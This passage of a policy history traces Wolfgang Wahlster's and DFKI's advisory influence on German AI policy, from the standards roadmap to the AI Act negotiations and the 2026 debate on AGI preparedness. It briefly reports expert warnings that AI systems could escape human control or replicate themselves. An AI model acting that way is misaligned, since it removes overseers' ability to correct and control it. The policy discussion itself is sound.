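The first edition, DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), had 185 authors. (DKE is the standards body for electrical engineering.) The steering group, which by then had twenty members, adopted the final recommendations by consensus at a closed meeting with the heads of the working groups. The roadmap warned that AI lacked reliable quality criteria and test procedures. It proposed a national programme, "Trusted AI", to develop repeatable tests of a system's reliability, robustness, performance and functional safety. These tests could then serve as a basis for certificates. The roadmap also called for a quick first check of whether a system could endanger people's rights at all, so that developers of harmless applications could get on with their work.

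In their foreword, Wahlster and Christoph Winterhalter, the head of DIN, wrote that researchers still had a lot to do before anyone could certify AI components according to risk. This was true, and also convenient for DFKI, which does such research. A testing programme would have brought work to DFKI and to the TÜV companies, which earn their money from inspections and certificates and whose association was in the steering group.

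The economics ministry had commissioned the roadmap, and its minister, Peter Altmaier, welcomed it as a first step. The second edition, DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in December 2022, again with Wahlster and Winterhalter as its publishers. In a later brochure, DIN listed new committees and specifications that were putting the roadmap into practice, including one on explainability and one on requirements for AI testing tools. After Industrie 4.0, the roadmap is the easiest case in which to trace Wahlster's advisory work to a concrete result, although a handful of specifications is much less than the national programme his group had asked for.

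### Who else was in the room

DFKI was rarely the only adviser present. The table shows the people listed as members for DFKI and three comparable organisations. The Bundestag's list doesn't give employers, so the affiliations in that row come from other records. Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom was not yet in the standards group in 2019 but appears in DIN's *Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021).

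| Body | DFKI | acatech | Fraunhofer | Bitkom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrie 4.0 working group, 2012–2013 | Wahlster (led one subgroup) | Kagermann (co-chair) | Bauernhansl, Spath | Kempf |
| Bundestag inquiry commission, 2018–2020 | Krüger, Burchardt | – | – | Dehmel |
| Standards roadmap steering group, from 2019 | Wahlster (head), Koehler | – | Hecker | Dehmel |

Dehmel and Krüger sat in the same two project groups of the inquiry commission, both for the Christian Democrats. Stefan Heumann, who co-wrote the rival 2018 outline, sat on both the inquiry commission and the standards group. Several DFKI shareholders also had their own people in these bodies. SAP, Bosch and BMW were all in the Industrie 4.0 working group, so they did not need DFKI to represent them.

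We can learn from these lists who had access, and from title pages who put their name to a text, but not whether a ministry would have decided differently without Wahlster's involvement. For that we would need drafts, minutes or the memories of officials who had wanted something else. Wahlster's interview comes closest, but it covers only Industrie 4.0, and he has a stake in the story.

### The newer centres

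DFKI soon lost its special position. In a progress report of November 2019, the Bundesregierung (2019) listed it as one of six AI centres, together with university centres in Munich, Tübingen, Berlin, Dresden/Leipzig and Dortmund/Sankt Augustin. It planned to double the centres' funding by 2022. Since 2022 the five university centres have had permanent federal and state funding, while DFKI still has to win its funding project by project. The centre in Dortmund and Sankt Augustin became the Lamarr Institute, one of whose partners is a Fraunhofer institute that grew out of DFKI's old rival, the GMD.

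The new centres compete with DFKI for researchers and for the attention of ministers and journalists. In Science Media Center Germany's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), a press briefing on German AI research and its funding, Krüger shared the panel with professors from Tübingen and Darmstadt. The newer centres have made DFKI less exceptional, but it is still very large by comparison. idw's *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick* lists a little over 70 scientists at BIFOLD, the Berlin centre, while DFKI has about 960 staff.

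Companies themselves have also become more visible as advisers. The Christian Democrats invited representatives of Bitkom and the KI Bundesverband to a hearing on the bill to implement the EU's AI Act in Germany, according to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen*.

In 2021 Wahlster and Kagermann again tried to set the agenda, using a full-page newspaper article to call for industrial AI as the second phase of Industrie 4.0. According to the GDNÄ, a scientific society of which Wahlster is a former president, he was due to present the plans to the government that May.

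There is less evidence for 2025 and 2026, because DFKI's most recent declared grants are for 2024. Part of the debate has also moved to the EU level. When the Greens questioned the Bundesregierung (2025) about its plans for AI in research, they began with a European Commission proposal of October 2025 for a virtual European institute that would pool computing power and data. DFKI already earns part of its income from EU projects, but in a European institute it would compete with many more centres than the five it competes with in Germany.

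## How far German policy shares his view, and why

German governments have usually described AI much as Wahlster does, as a tool that should assist people and strengthen German industry, and like him they want systems that experts can explain and test. Their position is less similar to his on loss of control. For years the government left the subject out of its plans, but it did not argue, as he did in 2015, that the danger was science fiction.

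### Four themes in three texts

Three documents cover most of the period: the national AI strategy of 2018, the inquiry commission's final report of October 2020, and the Hightech Agenda, which the current government adopted in July 2025 as a programme for six key technologies. The table rates how closely each matches four of Wahlster's themes.

| Wahlster's theme | Strategy, 2018 | Inquiry commission, 2020 | Hightech Agenda, 2025 |
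|---|---|---|---|
| AI should assist people | Close | Close | Loose |
| Industrial use is Germany's strength | Close | Loose | Close |
| Systems should be explainable and certifiable | Close | Close | Loose |
| Loss of control is science fiction | Loose | Loose | Absent |

In 2018 the government promised that works councils, which a firm's staff elect to represent them, would keep their say when employers introduce AI. The inquiry commission made "human-centred" AI its guiding idea. Wahlster's factory robot, which lets the worker set the pace, would fit easily with both positions. Assistance is less prominent in the Hightech Agenda, which is mainly about growth and technological independence.

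The government also wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a mark of quality and planned to build on the country's position in Industrie 4.0. The commission had a broader focus, with project groups on the economy, the state, health and the media. The current government has returned its focus to industry and wants AI to account for a tenth of economic output by 2030. But it also wants one of the EU's planned "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. This differs from the view in Wahlster's 2017 speech, in which he expected pure machine learning to reach its limits soon.

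The match on explanation and certificates is the easiest to connect to Wahlster, because he led the work on the standards roadmap. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) records a hearing on generative AI in May 2023, at which Gerhard Schabhüser, vice-president of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), praised the roadmap but thought Germany had then wasted two years. He told members of parliament that explainability mattered most where decisions depended on AI, and that certification still needed basic research. Wahlster's pyramid of risks is harder to credit to one person, because the federal Data Ethics Commission had published a five-level pyramid in October 2019, before he described his own in the interview with Rückert.

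In its 2018 strategy, the government distinguished "strong" AI, which would equal or surpass human intelligence, from "weak" AI, which solves particular problems, and based its plans on the weak kind. The strategy relied on this distinction instead of making an argument about loss of control. This limited its scope without committing the government to the view that strong AI was impossible, but in practice nobody got the job of preparing for it. None of the inquiry commission's six project groups dealt with the control of very capable systems either.

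### A history of AI for the public debate

A small research grant shows how such a framing can enter a project before the work begins. From October 2019 to December 2023, the research ministry paid the Deutsches Museum in Munich to study the history of AI in West Germany. Wahlster supported this project, called IGGI. In their final report to the ministry, *IGGI*, Seising and Piel (2024) wrote that the project's findings would help counter exaggerated populist statements, by which they meant both fears of AI and "euphoric fantasies of salvation".

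Wahlster had made the same pairing in 2015, when he treated hopes of superintelligence and fear of it as two products of the same hype. This pairing counts the fear as an exaggeration before anyone has examined it. A history of expert systems can show that earlier predictions failed, but not whether people will be able to control a much more capable system. Seising and Piel's June 2024 report still included the sentence, more than a year after the public argument over a pause in AI development.

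IGGI is weak evidence of Wahlster's influence, though. The historians were responsible for their own wording, and anyone applying to a research ministry has a reason to promise something useful for public debate. Most of the work was ordinary history, with archive visits and more than 40 recorded interviews. Seising and Piel name Krüger and Siekmann of DFKI among their contacts, but also the directors of its five university rivals. The ministry's money did not produce a flattering account of the ministry either. Tschandl's chapter, which includes complaints about how officials favoured DFKI, comes from the same circle of historians.

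In its 2018 strategy, the government divided weak AI into five fields. One of them, human-machine interaction through speech, images and gestures, was Wahlster's speciality for most of his career. This is little evidence that he shaped the list, because German AI researchers had been dividing their field in similar ways for decades, and any of them could have given the ministry such a list. The project's historians also divided the subject similarly, into automated proof, language, images, expert systems and cognitive science.

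### Other reasons for the same view

Manufacturing makes up roughly a fifth of the German economy, about twice its share in the United States, so the German government would have wanted AI for machine tools and cars even without Wahlster's influence.

Labour law explains much of the interest in assistance. Since 1972 works councils have had a say over technology that can monitor employees, and since 2021 they have been able to call in an outside expert when they have to assess AI. German employers therefore have to explain new systems to their staff, regardless of what computer scientists think. DFKI supported this approach at the 2023 hearing, where its researcher Christian Kellermann told the committee that works councils often know better than managers what training employees need. The Social Democrats had invited him, according to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen*. He had earlier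 co-written a study of AI and work for the Hans Böckler Foundation, which belongs to the trade union movement, so it is hard to separate DFKI's view from the unions' in his case.

In his written statement, *Anwendungsmöglichkeiten von Foundation Models und Auswirkungen auf Arbeit und Beschäftigung*, Kellermann (2023) also raised a problem for the ideal of assistance. He cited an experiment in which people who programmed with an AI assistant left more security holes in their code but believed they had left fewer. He suggested training models to point out ambiguities in a request instead of satisfying the user as fast as possible. A human in charge is less of a safeguard if the assistant makes them overconfident, and Wahlster's control-room example did not cover this problem.

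Data-protection law also supports explanation and human responsibility. EU law has restricted decisions made purely by computer since the directive of 1995, long before Germany had an AI strategy. Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data-protection commissioner, told the same hearing that his office had to look inside AI systems anyway if they processed personal data. He had asked ChatGPT for his biography, and it had incorrectly described him as a lawyer instead of a computer scientist.

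The EU's AI Act can explain the overlap with Wahlster's view only in the later texts, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, after the German strategy and the inquiry commission's report. Since then, the Act has made sorting AI by risk the normal way to discuss regulation in Berlin, regardless of Wahlster's influence.

It is harder to say how far German researchers came to doubt the danger independently of DFKI. Four of them discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match people at practically every mental task, in the Science Media Center's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (December 2023). Kristian Kersting of Darmstadt did not expect AGI in the foreseeable future, because the tasks were far too difficult. He said that ChatGPT still could not blow out a birthday candle. His example resembles Wahlster's bicycle example, but Kersting also leads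 a research department at DFKI, so his view is weak evidence of opinion outside it.

Jessica Heesen, a philosopher in Tübingen, called it almost a marketing trick that OpenAI imagined a malicious superintelligence and conveniently supplied the tools to deal with it. She also objected that the discussion was too narrow, because it treated ethics as a machine learning problem and neglected who gains from AI and who suffers. Heesen distrusted the companies that raised the alarm, while Wahlster doubted that machines could become dangerous by themselves, but either view would have given a minister little reason to prepare for loss of control.

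### The dispute over general-purpose models

The best test of these explanations is Germany's position on the AI Act in 2023, when the government had to decide whether to support binding rules specifically for developers of general-purpose models.

At the May hearing Jonas Andrulis, the head of the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha, argued against rules for what he called base technology. He said nobody expects a computer manufacturer to stop people from writing nasty letters on its machines, and his company could neither foresee nor control what its customers did with its models. Rasmus Rothe of the KI Bundesverband added that heavy regulation would help the American giants, which could pay hundreds of lawyers. Both men ran companies that would have had to bear the costs, but Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), also worried about small firms. He wanted a few minimum standards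 for all models, with most duties tied to risky uses. Schabhüser of the BSI broadly agreed with Hacker.

Sandra Wachter of Oxford disagreed. She compared a general-purpose model to a potter's clay. If the clay is poisonous, the vase will be too, so the supplier must share responsibility with the potter and the buyer. She argued that problems such as bias and poor explainability were already in the model before anyone chose a use for it. Her analogy seems to describe such models better than Andrulis's comparison to a computer, because a developer decides what a model learns and which requests it refuses. Kellermann spoke mostly about jobs. In his written statement he asked for risk assessments that distinguish between uses, which mildly supports the use-based approach but is not a strong argument against rules for models.

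In November 2023 Germany joined France and Italy in a paper that rejected binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The digital minister, Volker Wissing, said the law should regulate applications and not the technology. Andrulis had told parliament nearly the same thing six months earlier. Press reports named Aleph Alpha as the company lobbying in Berlin and Mistral as the one lobbying in Paris. Aleph Alpha had just announced a funding round of about half a billion dollars, with Bosch and SAP among the investors. Both are also shareholders in DFKI, but their investment in Aleph Alpha gave them a direct interest in the rules.

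Wahlster is not known to have taken part. His pyramid of risks would have made Wissing's position sound reasonable to anyone who already thought that way. But France reached the same position without a DFKI or a Wahlster, though it did have a young company building large models. The wish to protect such a company explains the German position better than any scientist's view of AI does. It also explains the timing, because the government took a firm stand only when the negotiations threatened a particular firm.

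Despite this resistance, the negotiators agreed in December on binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable. Germany approved the law in February 2024.

### The people who disagreed

Before the May hearing, the Bundestag committee sent its experts a list of questions (*Fragenkatalog*). In question 10, it asked what they thought of the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. So members of parliament knew about the argument that Wahlster had dismissed eight years earlier, but none of them asked about the letter during the two hours of discussion at the hearing.

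In a written *Stellungnahme*, Hacker (2023) said regulation should concentrate on immediate risks, such as discrimination and data protection, without ignoring long-term ones. He thought a moratorium could be a good idea if all the important developers took part and it lasted long enough to produce sensible rules. But he saw no chance of all of them taking part, given relations with Russia and China, and did not think six months would be long enough. His objections are to the moratorium and leave open whether the danger is real, which makes his answer very different from Wahlster's "science fiction".

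Catelijne Muller, who heads the Dutch organisation ALLAI, came closest to supporting a delay. She said that if engineers could not build a car with brakes, people would give up the car, not the brakes. She argued that society could wait for developers to improve these systems, since most people had not known of them a few months before. The risks she listed included unexpected behaviour such as self-replication. When Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left party asked whether authorities should examine high-risk systems and general-purpose models before release, Muller said yes. Rothe, speaking for the industry, conceded that there were long-term risks but said nobody yet knew what they would look like.

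Holger Hoos, who had signed the letter, went further at the December briefing, saying that research aiming to create AGI today "should be banned". He agreed with Kersting that AGI was still a long way off, but argued that society was nowhere near ready to handle such a system responsibly and that, after the surprise of ChatGPT, few people would rule out another sudden jump. He also expected harm long before AGI, from people who credit a fluent chatbot with abilities it lacks.

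Hoos and Wahlster thus assessed the technology similarly but drew opposite conclusions. Wahlster saw the distance to superintelligence as a reason to stop worrying, while Hoos saw it as time to set limits. Hoos had the stronger argument, because limits are of little use if they are set after the system exists. But his assessment is also out of date, since he described ChatGPT's ability to reason as extremely limited, which is no longer true of the leading models.

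Even Kersting did not think anyone should build AGI. He suggested that it might be illegal in Germany because cloning is, and he saw no difference between copying a person in cells and in silicon. His legal argument is doubtful, since the German ban concerns human embryos. Still, two of the panel's computer scientists, one of them from DFKI, opposed the goal that several American companies had openly set themselves, so a government that wanted scientific support for a stricter policy could have found some.

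### The change in 2026

By 2026 Bitkom, the lobby for German digital companies, had adopted a premise that Wahlster rejected. In July, its *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026) called on the government to make preparation for AGI a national priority. Bitkom considered it plausible that AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. It listed loss of control among the risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and mass manipulation.

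Bitkom based this on surveys of researchers, statements by company heads and scientists, forecasting platforms and measured trends. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI was early 2033. The evaluator METR measures progress by the length of programming tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a human professional would need. According to Bitkom, this length had doubled for the best models about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every three months since 2024. Bitkom acknowledged weaknesses in each kind of evidence, such as company heads' interest in making bold predictions, but concluded that planners could no longer responsibly ignore the possibility.

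Bitkom asked for simpler rules for data centres, better conditions for venture capital, easier access to data, more public spending and procurement, more AI specialists, and more AI expertise in government. Only the last of these could easily include testing whether people can control a model. The association had already wanted more public money in 2018, and eight years later it responded to a much more alarming picture of AI by asking for investment again.

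There is a serious argument for this recommendation, which is that a country without models of its own has little say over how others build or supply them. In June 2026 a US export order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models, and the company temporarily switched them off altogether. But more data centres would not make a badly controlled system safer, and a race to catch up could leave less time for checking. One would also expect an association of digital companies to recommend this course.

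In September, Karl Lauterbach, a Social Democrat and former health minister, gave a different kind of warning, one that does not require an AI to escape control. He told Gaugele, in *Lauterbach*, that AI could "very soon" develop substances that terrorists could use. Wahlster accepted misuse by terrorists as one of the dangers of AI in both 2015 and 2017, so Lauterbach's warning differs from his view mainly in its urgency.

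The same month, Judith Simon, an ethicist at the University of Hamburg, accused AI companies of negligence. She argued in Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Entwicklung verlangsamen reicht nicht, man muss sie zuerst sicherer machen* (2026) that slowing development was not enough and that developers had to make AI safer first. Heesen, by contrast, had treated talk of dangerous AI in 2023 largely as advertising for the companies.

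The federal government has changed its position less than the debate around it has changed. It formally accepted the danger in November 2023, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned problems of control. Later that month, it opposed binding rules for such models in negotiations in Brussels. The two positions are compatible if one trusts voluntary commitments, but they suggest that the declaration had little influence on the negotiations.

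Much of the responsibility now lies with the EU. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises this. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of those risks. Germany is therefore part of a system that treats this danger as serious, although it tried to keep the rules for these models voluntary.

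In July 2026, Bitkom saw no comprehensive German strategy for very powerful AI. It welcomed the government's decision to set up a "Task-Force KI" to coordinate AI policy between ministries, and said this group or a similar one should take up the questions raised by AGI. At the hearing three years earlier, Doris Weßels, a professor in Kiel, had recommended a cross-ministry unit. There is no public sign so far that the task force has dealt with loss of control or will test frontier models itself.
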